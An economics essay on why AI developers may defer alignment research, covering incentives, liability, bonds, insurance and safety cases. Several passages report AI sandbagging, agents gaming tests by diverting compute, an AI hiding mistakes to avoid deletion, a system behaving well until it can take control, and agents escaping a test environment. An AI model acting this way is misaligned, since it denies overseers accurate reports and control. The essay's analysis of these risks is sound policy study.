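Outsiders could read the team's papers and notice when its leaders resigned, but they could not see how much computing power OpenAI had secured, how much of it the team received, or what else the company counted as safety. Employees knew more, but those who left had to sign agreements that let the company take back their shares if they criticised it. Altman said he had not known about this clause and that OpenAI had never used it. The company later promised the senators it would not enforce its non-disparagement agreements.

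Even an inspector with full access to the company's records would have had trouble judging whether it kept the pledge. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, is an alignment method that also makes a chatbot more pleasant to use. If a company labelled 20 percent of its computing as safety and used three-quarters of that to train its chatbot this way, only 5 percent of its computing would be left for other safety work. The inspector would need a definition of safety research as well as a measurement of how much computing the company used for it.

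The case meets the conditions for moral hazard, since the public could not observe the company's care and would bear much of the loss from a failure. But this does not prove that OpenAI gave the team less computing power for that reason. Its leaders may have honestly expected more benefit from other uses of the chips. According to Kahn's sources, Sutskever was the only team member with enough influence to win the argument for more, and he had stopped taking part. A company that bore the whole loss could have made the same decision for these reasons.

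### When a company rewards only what it can measure

Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 why someone with several tasks may neglect the ones that are hard to measure. Teachers who are paid for their pupils' test scores have a reason to spend less time on curiosity and clear thinking, which the tests do not measure. The school may do better by paying a fixed salary, even though this gives teachers less reason to work hard on anything.

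Here is a simple example. A team has 100 working days to divide between product work and safety research. Its members want to do both well, but each extra day on one task matters a little less to them than the day before. If they spend x days on products and y days on safety, their satisfaction is

w × √x + √y.

Without a bonus, w is 1 and they divide their time equally. A bonus for product milestones raises w, and they then choose x and y so that x/y = w². Suppose also that the value of their work to everyone affected is √(x × y), because products and safety research are each worth little without the other.

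| Weight on product work (w) | Days on products | Days on safety | Product output (√x) | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 50 |
| 2 | 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 40 |
| 3 | 90 | 10 | 9.5 | 30 |
| 10 | 99 | 1 | 9.9 | 10 |

A manager who sees only product output will think the bonus is working. The bonus could still be worth paying if it made the team work harder overall, but with a weight of 2, the team would have to work 125 days instead of 100 to restore the original value.

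Investors and customers can see an AI developer's revenue, release dates and scores on capability tests, and they reward the company for them. They find it much harder to see whether the company has made progress on a theory of generalisation. Even a company with good motives can therefore put most of its effort into what gets rewarded.

A developer cannot use the obvious remedy of weakening the bonus, because it cannot tell its customers to care less about products. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggested dividing the work into separate jobs, so that strongly rewarded tasks do not compete for the time of people whose work is hard to measure. The Superalignment team was set up this way. Its researchers did not have to build products, but they still depended on executives who faced the same conflict when dividing the chips between safety and products.

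Another remedy is to measure safety and reward it. This helps with the measurable part of safety research, but it may draw effort from the rest, as the product bonus does. After Leike resigned, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described an approach that emphasizes testing models under development much more than theories about how to make future models safe. The multitask result predicts that a company will drift in this direction because managers can see test results, though Altman and Brockman may well be right that tests teach more than theory.

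The result applies only to tasks that compete with each other. If safety research also improves the product, a bonus for improving the product also rewards the research. Developers are therefore likely to do plenty of work on reliability and much less on dangers that today's customers will never encounter.

### How developers of AI agents rank risks

Lee, He and colleagues (2026), in *The Perils of Agency*, found this pattern in interviews with 35 IBM developers who build AI agents for customers. Each developer ranked five risks to their own product and explained the order. They mostly talked about how well the agent would perform its task (14 of the 35), whether people would use it (13), failures after release (12), and legal compliance (11). They paid less attention to wider harms such as job loss.

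Many developers had put off safety measures for ordinary reasons. Twenty-two mentioned engineering costs, ten mentioned competing business priorities, and nine mentioned time pressure. One had ranked the risk that the agent would exploit people's trust low because it was "much longer along the road map, not right now". Fifteen said some risks came from components built by other teams or lay outside their responsibility. One developer, who had made his agent's results as reproducible as he could, thought the remaining problems were "basically the organization's responsibility".

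The interviews also contain some evidence against a purely commercial explanation. Some developers ranked a risk higher because nobody yet knew how to reduce it, which is the opposite of putting easy work first. The attention to legal compliance suggests that a legal rule can make harm to outsiders a risk to the product.

These numbers show how many people raised each point, and Lee and colleagues warn against treating one company's staff as representative. IBM's AI agents for customer support are also very different from an automated alignment researcher. But everyone in the sample had already worked on reducing the risks of AI agents, so it probably leans towards developers who take risk seriously.

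### An AI researcher as an agent

In the second delegation, the developer becomes the principal and delegates to the AI. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, argue that economists' tools for managing human agents can also help people manage AI. They think AI systems can cut corners on delegated work much as people do. People cannot fully explain their goals to an AI, and it also acquires goals from other sources. Some systems have concealed their abilities to avoid a task.

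They propose treating an AI agent as if it wanted to maximise the payment for a task minus the cost of doing it. They admit that this partly conflates the AI with the company that sells it. Their main example is a decline in how well Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, handled complex engineering tasks. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed the decline to letting the model decide how long to think and setting the default effort level to medium. Less thinking saves the company money, but the user gets worse work and cannot easily see why.

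This is a good example of moral hazard between a company and its customers, but a weaker one of moral hazard in the AI, which received none of the savings. With automated alignment, the company that provides the AI also uses it, so this conflict largely disappears. The developer still has to worry about what its AI learned to aim for in training.

The comparison with a human agent holds in one important respect, because the principal has to judge hidden effort from imperfect evidence. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen describe an experiment in which an AI service could send a user's task to any of three models without the user seeing which. The user could check the length of the answer for free, or pay to compare it with a reference answer from another, costly model. Under the best contract, the user paid the service 3 cents for a long answer without checking it further. The user ran the comparison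 on short answers and paid 47 cents for those that compared well. On average, the user did 14 percent better than with the best simpler contract.

A developer could use the same principle to decide which research to check closely. But the user in this experiment knew in advance how often each model's answers compared well with the reference. A developer checking research at the limit of what its best AI can do doesn't have these figures, and may not have a reference answer it can trust.

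The comparison with a human agent fails in several other ways:

- A fine or dismissal hurts a person. A developer can retrain or delete an AI, but this works as a threat only if the AI acts to avoid it, and an AI that did so might also hide its mistakes.
- Pay changes what a person gains by working hard, while training changes the AI itself. This gives the developer more control, but the result may differ from what it intended.
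- Professional standards and common sense help a person when instructions are unclear. An AI has no such background of its own except what it has picked up in training.
- A developer can give copies of an AI the same task many times, change one detail, and look at its internal activity. No employer can do this with a person.

The multitask problem is also worse with an AI because an AI needs no compensation for an uncertain reward. Holmstrom's repairman, from the earlier example, disliked having his income depend on luck, so the best contract tied his pay only partly to results. A developer can base an AI's training entirely on a score and make the incentive as strong as it likes. This resembles the last row of the table above, where the measured task has ten times the weight of the other and receives 99 of the 100 days.

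An AI does not have to trade off scored and unscored work in this way, because training on scored work may also teach habits that improve unscored work. Chen and colleagues found some sign of this, since methods that improved several benchmarks at once also worked on a hidden one. Methods developed with a single benchmark did not generalise, which is what one would expect from the multitask result.

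### Can market prices keep an AI agent in line?

A company loses money when its AI wastes computing power, so one might hope that business pressure would limit the problem. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, examines this hope. In the model of Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, many small firms each give an AI agent a fixed amount of computing capacity. The agent uses some of it for productive work and diverts the rest to an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it. The firm's owner knows what the agent values but cannot control how it uses the capacity. The agent maximises

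m × profit + score from the unauthorised task.

Here m is the share of profit that the firm can expect to keep after a possible disaster affecting the whole economy:

m = 1 − q × (share of income lost in the disaster)

q = 1 − e^(−ξX)

The chance of disaster, q, rises with X, the total capacity that all agents divert, and ξ sets how fast it rises.

More diversion has two opposing effects on the agents' incentives. It leaves less AI doing useful work, so firms want fewer workers and wages fall. This scarcity and the lower wages make each remaining unit of useful AI more profitable. Since the agents care partly about profit, this discourages further diversion. But more diversion also makes a disaster more likely. This reduces the profit that firms can expect to keep but does not affect the score, so productive work becomes less attractive to the agents.

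The economy can therefore settle at more than one level of diversion. In Pinter's illustration, a disaster destroys 99 percent of income, and agents divert about 3, 35 or 87 percent of capacity. The middle level is unstable. His equations give these approximate values for the other two:

| | Low diversion | High diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Capacity diverted | 3% | 87% |
| Chance of disaster | 14% | 99% |
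| Share of profit that firms can expect to keep | 86% | 2% |
| Profit from one more unit of useful AI, before any disaster | 0.20 | 1.02 |
| The same profit after allowing for disaster | 0.18 | 0.02 |

Useful AI is five times as profitable at the high level, so market incentives strongly favor it. But the agents expect almost all of that profit to disappear, and they keep pursuing the score. If every agent expects the others to behave well, the same agents with the same aims divert very little.

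Pinter also finds that an agent with a bad aim need not act on it, because productive work can always be the better choice if the agent values the score only slightly. In his example, raising the weight on the score by about 60 percent changes the only stable outcome from no diversion to the high level of diversion. At weights in between, the outcome depends on what the agents expect of each other.

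The firms in the basic model tend to install too much AI. Each takes wages and the risk of disaster as given, although together they affect both. In one example, they install 1 unit of capacity when 0.86 would be best for people. This externality adds to the owners' problems with their own agents. With two industries, the result can reverse, because expanding one can make the other's product scarcer and its agents more productive. A charge on AI capacity may then help in one industry and hurt in the other.

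Pinter's result on verification is the most relevant to automated alignment. In his model, owners can pay for verification, such as hidden tests, that makes the unauthorised task less rewarding. If every firm verifies more, its agents divert less, but wages rise and offset part of the effect. More verification therefore does not always make people better off, but moving a little money from AI capacity to verification does, under the conditions he sets out, because it reduces the danger without reducing useful output. This favours a developer that builds a little less and verifies a little more over one that tries to add verification while expanding at full speed.

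To gauge the likely size of the problem, Pinter asked four language models for plausible inputs, three times each. Their central answers imply that agents divert between 1 and 7 percent of capacity, the chance of disaster is at most 1.3 percent in a year, and there is only one equilibrium. But two of the 36 scenarios the models supplied imply much higher chances of disaster, about 68 and 83 percent. Pinter calls the exercise exploratory, and guesses by language models are poor evidence about how language models will behave.

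Even if Pinter is right about ordinary business, market discipline would probably do little for alignment research. It works in his model because the agent cares about profit and diversion reduces profit. A software company notices when its product doesn't work, but a flawed study of whether the next AI system is safe may not reduce its developer's sales until that system fails. Misleadingly good results could raise profits in the meantime by allowing an earlier launch. The model also leaves out research that is honest but wrong, since an agent that tries to do useful work and fails is not diverting anything.

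### How weak checks affect the public's position

Any trouble the developer has in checking its AI is passed on to the public. Suppose the AI's research is sound 90 percent of the time if the developer supervises it carefully and 50 percent if it doesn't. Careless supervision saves the developer 75. Outsiders cannot see the supervision, so a government can penalise the developer only if a check finds unsound research. Let c be the chance that the check catches such research. Careful supervision then reduces the chance of a penalty by 0.4 × c, and is worthwhile for the developer only if

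penalty × 0.4 × c > 75.

| Unsound research that the check catches | Penalty needed to make care worthwhile |
|---|---|
| 100% | 188 |
| 50% | 375 |
| 20% | 938 |
| 5% | 3,750 |

A weaker check therefore requires a larger penalty, which the developer may be unable to pay. The firm in the earlier liability example had assets of 500, so no penalty would make it take care unless the check caught at least 37.5 percent of unsound research. In the trial mentioned earlier, human reviewers found only about a third of the major errors in a paper.

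Good results are also weaker evidence that the developer is careful when the check misses more unsound research. Suppose outsiders start with an even chance that the developer is careful. A pass raises this to 64 percent if the check catches all unsound research, but only to 52 percent if it catches a fifth. With the weaker check, careful developers pass 98 percent of the time and careless ones 90 percent, so outsiders would need to see many passes to tell them apart. Even then, the passes would help only if the checks did not all miss the same problems.

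The tools developers use to check AI may not be much better than the AI itself. Seventeen of the developers interviewed by Lee and colleagues worried that their controls were inconsistent, many of which themselves relied on language models. One said such a control introduced "another point of failure". Ten had trouble assessing the risks, often because nobody could say for certain what a correct answer would be.

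A developer with weak checks may not know whether its own research is sound, so it could mislead the public without lying. But it knows how much it spent on checking, and outsiders still can't see this. Moral hazard in the strict sense would remain in that spending decision. If something goes wrong, the developer can also blame an unforeseeable error by the AI, and a court may struggle to tell such an error from careless supervision.

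Automation could make safety research easier for the public to check. An AI researcher, unlike a human one, can leave a complete record of what it did, and others can rerun the experiment with the same system. But the developer owns the records, and outsiders would still need the skill to interpret them.

The 2023 pledge would also mean less if a developer made it today. Computing power was then a rough but useful measure of effort, because human researchers would have used it and judged the results. A developer with automated researchers could devote the full 20 percent of computing power to alignment, publish proof that it had done so, and still not know whether any of the research was right.

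## Ways to make those who promise a later fix bear its cost

In theory, a developer takes more care when it bears more of the loss. Economists have tested this on companies in other dangerous industries by studying what happened after a legislature or court changed who pays for the damage.

### Oil wells and toxic waste

An old oil or gas well can pollute groundwater and leak methane until it is plugged, which typically costs $20,000 to $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Small drillers in Texas could avoid this cost by going bankrupt and leaving their wells to the state. In 2001, Texas passed a law requiring every driller to buy a bond to cover environmental damage the driller could not pay for. Insurers set the price of each bond based on the driller's finances and safety record, according to the American Economic Association's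 *Risky business* (2019).

Drillers had to comply when they next renewed their annual licences, between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigns the renewal months, so no firm could choose a late one. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, used this to compare firms that already had a bond with firms that did not need one yet. He also compared the years before and after the law. Boomhower's online appendix gives these results:

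| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | From 16.5% to 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of firms leaving the industry in a year | From 7.0% to 7.1% |
| Wells abandoned by firms that closed | From about 16 a month to 3 |
| Violations of water protection rules, per lease | Down about 23% |
| Blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well), per active rig | Down about 69% |
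| Output of the smallest four-fifths of firms | Down about 5% |

Some firms improved their practices, and many of the worst closed. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Using Louisiana, which had no such rule change, as a comparison, Boomhower estimated that blowouts fell by 51 percent. But his blowout records cover whole states, so he could not tell from them which firms became safer.

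The bonds achieved this although they were small. They covered only a sixth of Texas's clean-up costs in 2015, according to the Pulitzer Center (2021). *Managing Environmental Liability* finds that bonds are too small to cover the cost of plugging the average abandoned well in 11 of the 13 states it compares. So a bond can improve a company's behaviour without covering the whole loss, though taxpayers still pay the rest.

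Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, studied a change in the opposite direction. American law lets the government charge a company for cleaning up a toxic site, even after the site has closed. If a subsidiary ran the site and cannot pay, the government may try to charge its parent company. In *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court made this harder. The ruling mattered most in regions where lower courts had held parents responsible more readily, and changed little elsewhere. Akey and Appel could therefore compare plants with the same parent, or using the same chemicals, across the two kinds of region. Their data covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each.

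Over the next five years, plants whose parent companies had gained protection put 5 to 9 percent more toxic waste into the ground than the other plants. They also made 15 to 17 percent fewer pollution-reducing changes to equipment and production processes. Their output did not measurably change. The extra pollution came mostly from subsidiaries less able to pay for a clean-up, and from plants whose parents were near financial distress or already had environmental liabilities.

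A developer that defers safety research does something similar. Like cleaner equipment, safety research is an early expense that adds little to output. The plants spent less on cleaner equipment and kept producing at the same rate. But the effect was moderate, and most plants kept most of their pollution control. A developer shouldn't be expected to give up all safety work because others would bear the loss, or to do all the safety work society needs because it has posted a bond.

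The Texan evidence is harder to apply to AI. Four-fifths of the drillers had revenue below about $1 million a year, and insurers could look up how often wells leak and what it costs to plug them. The leading AI developers can pay for ordinary accidents, like the largest drillers, whose violations hardly changed. They resemble small drillers only in a catastrophe, when they couldn't pay for the damage. Texas also became safer because production moved from weak firms to strong ones. In AI, the strongest companies build the most dangerous systems, so there may be no safer company to take over.

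### A bond that changes the decision

In the deferral test, postponing the research saves 75, and research that comes too late causes a loss of 10,000. A developer that bears 1 percent of the loss will lose 100 if that happens. Suppose it must also post a bond, which it forfeits if the loss occurs. With p again standing for the extra chance of being late, it now does the research on time if

p × (100 + bond) > 75.

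| Extra chance of being late | Smallest bond that makes the developer act now |
|---|---|
| 20% | 275 |
| 5% | 1,400 |
| 1% | 7,400 |
| 0.75% | 9,900 |

If the chance is 5 percent, a bond of 1,500, less than a sixth of the possible loss, raises the developer's expected loss from deferral from 5 to 80, and the developer does the research. But to make the developer agree with society in every case, the bond has to cover everything the developer would not otherwise pay, which is 9,900.

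Bonds can also discourage sensible waiting. Suppose the extra chance of being late is only 0.5 percent, so everyone would be better off if the developer deferred. The 1,500 bond stays in an account for two years, when the developer could have earned an extra 5 percent a year by using the money in the business. Deferral then costs 25 for the research, about 8 in expected losses and 150 in forgone earnings. If the developer can get the bond back by finishing the research, it will spend 100 on the research today rather than defer at a cost of 183. A bond that earns a normal return while locked up would reduce this problem.

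Companies may also transfer the risk to a company with fewer assets to lose. Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman found in *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* that American firms often sell low-revenue wells, especially to low-revenue firms. The wells produce about as much after the sale, but the new owners are less likely to plug them. An AI developer could similarly move a risky project into a thinly funded subsidiary or license a model to a start-up. The best defence is to require the bond from whoever trains the system and keep it in place after a sale.

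A catastrophe bond would use investors' money to cover the damage from an AI disaster. As AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* describes it, investors put up collateral in a separate legal entity, and the developer pays them a regular fee. If a defined disaster occurs, the collateral becomes available to cover it. Because this money is set aside in advance, it is there even if the developer cannot pay. The bond does less to solve moral hazard, because the investors lose the collateral and the bond gives the developer a reason to take care only if carelessness raises its fee.

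For the worst losses, no bond is large enough. Suppose that a developer saves $1 billion by postponing a piece of research, and that the delay adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that costs $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. The delay adds $100 billion to the average loss, a hundred times what it saves. To change the decision, a bond has to exceed

$1 billion / 0.001 = $1 trillion.

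A bond of $1 trillion is more than four times the money Anthropic had after selling shares in November. A bond of $237 billion would take all of that money, and it works only if the delay adds more than 0.42 percentage points of risk. Neither bond works if the disaster kills everyone, because nobody would be left to collect it.

### Charging for the disaster that nearly happened

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, proposes that courts charge developers for such risks before a catastrophe, which could leave no working courts. His essay for Noema starts from the judgment-proof problem, which is that a defendant can't pay damages greater than its assets. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, he therefore wants courts to add punitive damages for smaller accidents that could have been much worse.

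He would also make developers strictly liable. Under negligence law, a victim has to name a reasonable precaution that would have prevented the injury, and not building the system doesn't count. This is a serious obstacle when nobody knows how to make a system safe. Strict liability already applies to some activities that remain dangerous however carefully people do them, such as blasting with dynamite. Courts could treat training unpredictable AI systems the same way.

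A simple version of the calculation shows how the punitive damages would work. Suppose that postponing the research saves 75 and makes a catastrophe that would cost 10,000 more likely by 1 percentage point. It also makes a smaller accident of the same kind, costing 50, more likely by 10 points. The developer expects to pay nothing for the catastrophe, because it would be bankrupt or there would be no courts. Ordinary damages for the small accident add only 5 to its expected costs, so it defers. To make it count the catastrophe as well, the court has to add

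(1% × 10,000) / 10% = 1,000

to the damages for each small accident. Deferral then adds 105 to the developer's expected costs, and it does the research now.

The Hugging Face attack might have been a suitable case for awarding damages beyond Hugging Face's own losses. If the precautions that would have kept OpenAI's agents in their test environment would also make it harder for a later system to escape human control, the court could increase the award to reflect part of that larger danger.

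The scheme depends on small accidents happening before a catastrophe. If postponing the research made the small accident only half a percentage point more likely, the punitive damages would have to be 20,000, twice the cost of the catastrophe. Weil accepts, in a discussion of his summary *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that liability will not deter a disaster well if developers expect few warning accidents before it. A system that behaved well until it was strong enough to take control would be such a case.

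A reader of the summary raised a further problem: a company might learn to prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for example by blocking its agents from the one kind of network they had attacked. Weil's answer is to set punitive damages according to how strongly the small harm and the large risk are correlated, and to allow them only where the cheapest way to prevent one would also reduce the other. This principle is right, but a court would find it hard to apply because experts disagree enormously about the chance of an AI catastrophe. A judge who believed an accident revealed a 1 percent risk would award a hundred times as much as one who believed it revealed a 0.01 percent risk.

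Present law doesn't allow punitive damages without malice or recklessness, and courts have no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than judges to change this. Legislatures could also announce a new rule in advance, while judges must wait for a case, and the first cases might come too late if AI advances very quickly.

Geistfeld, in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, objects to strict liability for a different reason. Many victims already have health insurance or other cover. If the company's insurer pays for the same injuries, the company raises its prices and customers in effect pay for insurance twice. This leaves them worse off unless the added safety is worth more than the extra premiums. The objection matters for common injuries with modest costs, but it is weaker against punitive damages for near misses, because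 those damages are meant to change the developer's behaviour.

### Would insurers reward care?

The punitive award of 1,000 in the example would bankrupt a firm with assets of 500. Weil therefore wants legislatures to make developers carry liability insurance, in amounts that rise with the dangerous abilities of their systems. A company could train or deploy a system only if it found an insurer willing to sell it an affordable policy. This would help with overoptimism as well as moral hazard, since a developer that wrongly thinks its plan is safe would have to convince an insurer that would lose money if the plan failed.

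Such insurance works only if companies can be held liable. Comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025), which appear on the Institute for Law & AI's website but do not represent its views, criticise the suggestion that insurance alone would make companies bear their costs. If victims can't win a claim, the insurer has nothing to pay, so it will not charge much for the risk or spend much on preventing it.

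In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), Schwarcz and Wolff doubt that insurers would make AI safer even then, because of what happened with cyber insurance. In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to expand that market. Officials hoped insurers would find out which security measures worked and give discounts to companies that used them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers.

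The market grew, but the discounts mostly did not appear. Companies kept many attacks secret, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. Insurers relied on long questionnaires, but a company could truthfully answer that it encrypted its data even if it had done so badly. Since insurers could not tell careful customers from careless ones, most set premiums by revenue and industry. Then a wave of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised them, and many customers' premiums doubled or tripled.

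Insurers even made it harder to learn from attacks. The lawyers they supplied sometimes did not want investigators to record which safeguards had failed, in case the victims' lawyers obtained the report. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (2025), also by Schwarcz and Wolff, warns that AI insurers might likewise help their customers avoid paying damages rather than prevent harm.

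If a developer's premium depends only on its revenue, it pays the same whether it does the research now or in two years, so the premium gives it no reason to do the research sooner. In the earlier example of a laboratory whose insurer pays nine-tenths of the damage, the laboratory would accept ten times as much extra risk as society would. Compulsory insurance would then make moral hazard worse than if the laboratory were solvent and uninsured.

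Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, argues that even crude premiums can reduce danger. (Trout works for a company that insures AI, but the company did not fund the research.) A premium that rises with the scale of a company's operations makes expansion expensive, whether or not it rewards care. Postponing safety work is dangerous mostly when the developer keeps building in the meantime. A charge on each larger system would slow the building even if the insurer never looked at the developer's safety research, but it would slow careful developers as much as careless ones.

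Trout thinks cyber insurers are doing better now because they scan customers' systems continuously instead of relying on a yearly form. They have also agreed to require certain safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with making multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) standard. Schwarcz and Wolff acknowledge that insurers require it, but say insurers often lack good evidence about which safeguards work best.

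Nuclear power is Trout's best example for rare disasters. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor, while a government report estimated once in 20,000 years. With 100 reactors running, that would mean an incident every four years by the insurers' estimate and every 200 years by the government's. The insurers were roughly right. But nuclear engineers could study a fixed design, whereas an AI insurer would have to estimate the danger of a system that differs from all earlier ones and might behave differently during a test.

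The Texan bonds suggest that insurers can tell careful firms from careless ones when the firms have a track record. Insurers priced each driller's bond partly on its record, and the drillers with the worst records left. Insurers could probably do the same for AI accidents that happen often enough to leave a record. A first catastrophe has no such record, so in that case Schwarcz and Wolff's objection seems to me stronger than Trout's reply.

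Developers also can't comply with an insurance requirement if nobody sells the insurance. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a report that state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI damage from corporate policies. Trout proposes that developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. Developers understand the technology, and each would lose money if another was careless. If they refused, the government could require insurers to offer cover through a joint pool, as insurers do for some nuclear risks. If no cover were available, a law requiring it would stop development. Some of the law's supporters might welcome that, but it should be a deliberate choice.

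### No next step until the research is finished

A rule can prevent the step that would make a disaster possible, instead of charging the developer for the disaster. For example, it could forbid a developer to train a more capable system until the developer has finished a specified piece of safety research and an independent reviewer has accepted it. The developer could still postpone the research, but that would also delay its next system.

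This changes who pays for lateness. In the earlier example, a developer whose research was late preferred to keep building, because it bore all of the 200 lost by stopping but only 1 percent of the 10,000 lost by continuing. With the rule, it has to stop, so deferral costs it

25 + 200 × p.

It will defer only if the extra chance of being late is below 37.5 percent. This is also the limit for society as a whole, because there is no longer a disaster whose harm would be shared with others. The regulator needs to know only whether the research is finished and sound, not the chance of being late or the size of the disaster.

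The rule is most likely to fail at the review, because society and the developer have the same interest only while the review is reliable. Suppose the reviewer wrongly accepts late or unsound research one time in ten, and the developer then goes ahead. Society's limit falls to 6.4 percent because society now faces some chance of losing 10,000. The developer's limit rises slightly, to 39.5 percent, because a mistaken approval spares it a delay.

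Such a review usually takes the form of a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used safety cases. For advanced AI, it would be safer to require one before training continues as well as before deployment, because a dangerous system might escape control during training.

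A safety case also reverses the burden of proof in negligence law. The developer has to show that the system is safe, whereas in negligence the victim has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken. A gap in the developer's argument is enough reason to refuse approval. For instance, a developer that has left the theory of generalisation to a future AI will have trouble explaining why good behaviour in tests should continue in new situations.

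Critics can fairly reply that a developer would choose the evidence and write the argument, perhaps with AI systems that are good at sounding convincing. Bowkis and colleagues fear that such assessments could be persuasive but mistaken. Requiring safety cases could even make matters worse if officials approved weak ones and the public then relaxed. The rule therefore needs reviewers who can run their own experiments and reject a safety case without having to prove that the system is dangerous.

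Some research will still be hard to put into a rule. A regulator can require a developer's monitors to catch nine in ten planted errors, but it can't require the developer to understand generalisation, because nobody agrees on what would count as understanding it. A developer might then do all the measurable work on time and defer the rest, as the multitask theory would predict. One answer is to let reviewers refuse a safety case because an important question remains open, even if the developer has passed every required test.

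### Who can hold a developer to its promise?

Anthropic once had a rule of this kind for itself. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, defined levels of capability and the protections each would require. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put those protections in place before its models reached the next level.

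Anthropic removed the promise in February 2026. It said the industry had not reached the consensus on risks that the company had hoped for. It also argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). In a statement quoted in Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company mentioned "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments when competitors were "blazing ahead".

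The argument about competitors has some merit, since a developer can prevent only its own launch. But Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had competitors. A promise to pause is useful mainly when pausing is expensive, and a company that can withdraw the promise at that point is still free to choose whether to pause.

*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post from inside Anthropic, notes that the company had always been able to revise its policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. On this reading, Anthropic did not break its word, though people who had taken the policy as binding were mistaken. Zvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many close observers believe the company broke its commitments, and that some now place no value on any company's safety promises. Both sides agree that nobody outside Anthropic could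 have made it pause.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a safety roadmap, published risk reports and provisions for external review. These could let outsiders see more of how careful the company is, and so reduce moral hazard in the strict sense. They do not give outsiders a veto, and Anthropic's announcement describes the whole policy as voluntary.

OpenAI's policies also combine legal requirements with voluntary practices. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company's practices match California's law and the EU's code for general-purpose AI. A separate Preparedness Framework includes internal practices that go further than the law and that the company can change itself. In August 2026, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened its safeguards, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety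 Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026). This shows that a developer can stop an important project without a court order, but because no outsider had ordered the pause, none could have prolonged it.

| Arrangement | Who judges the developer | What can happen if it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Its own pledge to pause | The developer | It pauses, or changes the pledge |
| Evaluators who work inside the company by invitation | The evaluators, using the access they receive | Bad publicity, or the company ends the arrangement |
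| Reporting duties under California's SB 53 | The state | A fine of up to $1 million |
| A bond | Whoever holds the money | The developer loses the bond |
| A safety case required by law | A regulator | The developer may not take the next step |

Evaluators inside a company could see failed experiments, unfinished research and how much computing power the safety staff actually get. Outsiders had none of this information when they tried to judge OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of computing power for safety work. Inside evaluators might also catch more unsound research, which would lower the penalty needed to make careful supervision worthwhile.

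An evaluator who depends on the company for access and pay has a reason not to upset it. Evaluators are more independent if a law guarantees their access and a public body chooses and pays them. They also need to report to someone who can act on their findings. Discovering that crucial research is a year behind does little good if the company can start its next training run anyway.

An auditor can check whether a company has followed its own safety policy more easily than judge whether the policy is good enough. However, a law that punishes companies only for breaking their own policies gives them a reason to promise less. Audits protect the public better if the law also sets a minimum standard that companies cannot lower.

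California's penalties would do little to enforce such a minimum. Schwarcz and Wolff note that SB 53 limits the fine to $1 million even for an incident that causes more than $1 billion in damage. If the company lost nothing else, it would bear at most 0.1 percent of the damage. In the deferral test, a developer that bears so little of the damage postpones the research whatever the risk. Schwarcz and Wolff still support the law because its reporting duties will produce the data that regulators and insurers need.

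Voluntary policies can still help bring about better laws. GovAI describes them as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A legislature can more easily require what companies have already shown is possible. In Lehane (2026), *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs calls for mandatory national safety requirements that depend on what a system can do.

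Such requirements would remove much of Anthropic's reason for dropping its pledge, at least with respect to American rivals. A company that had to stop until it finished its research would know that its domestic competitors faced the same rule. It might even support strict enforcement, since it would lose customers if a rival were allowed to proceed with an empty safety case. But a national rule would not bind foreign developers, so the most careful American company could still have to wait while one of them went ahead. To remove that fear, governments would need an agreement that let each check the others' compliance.
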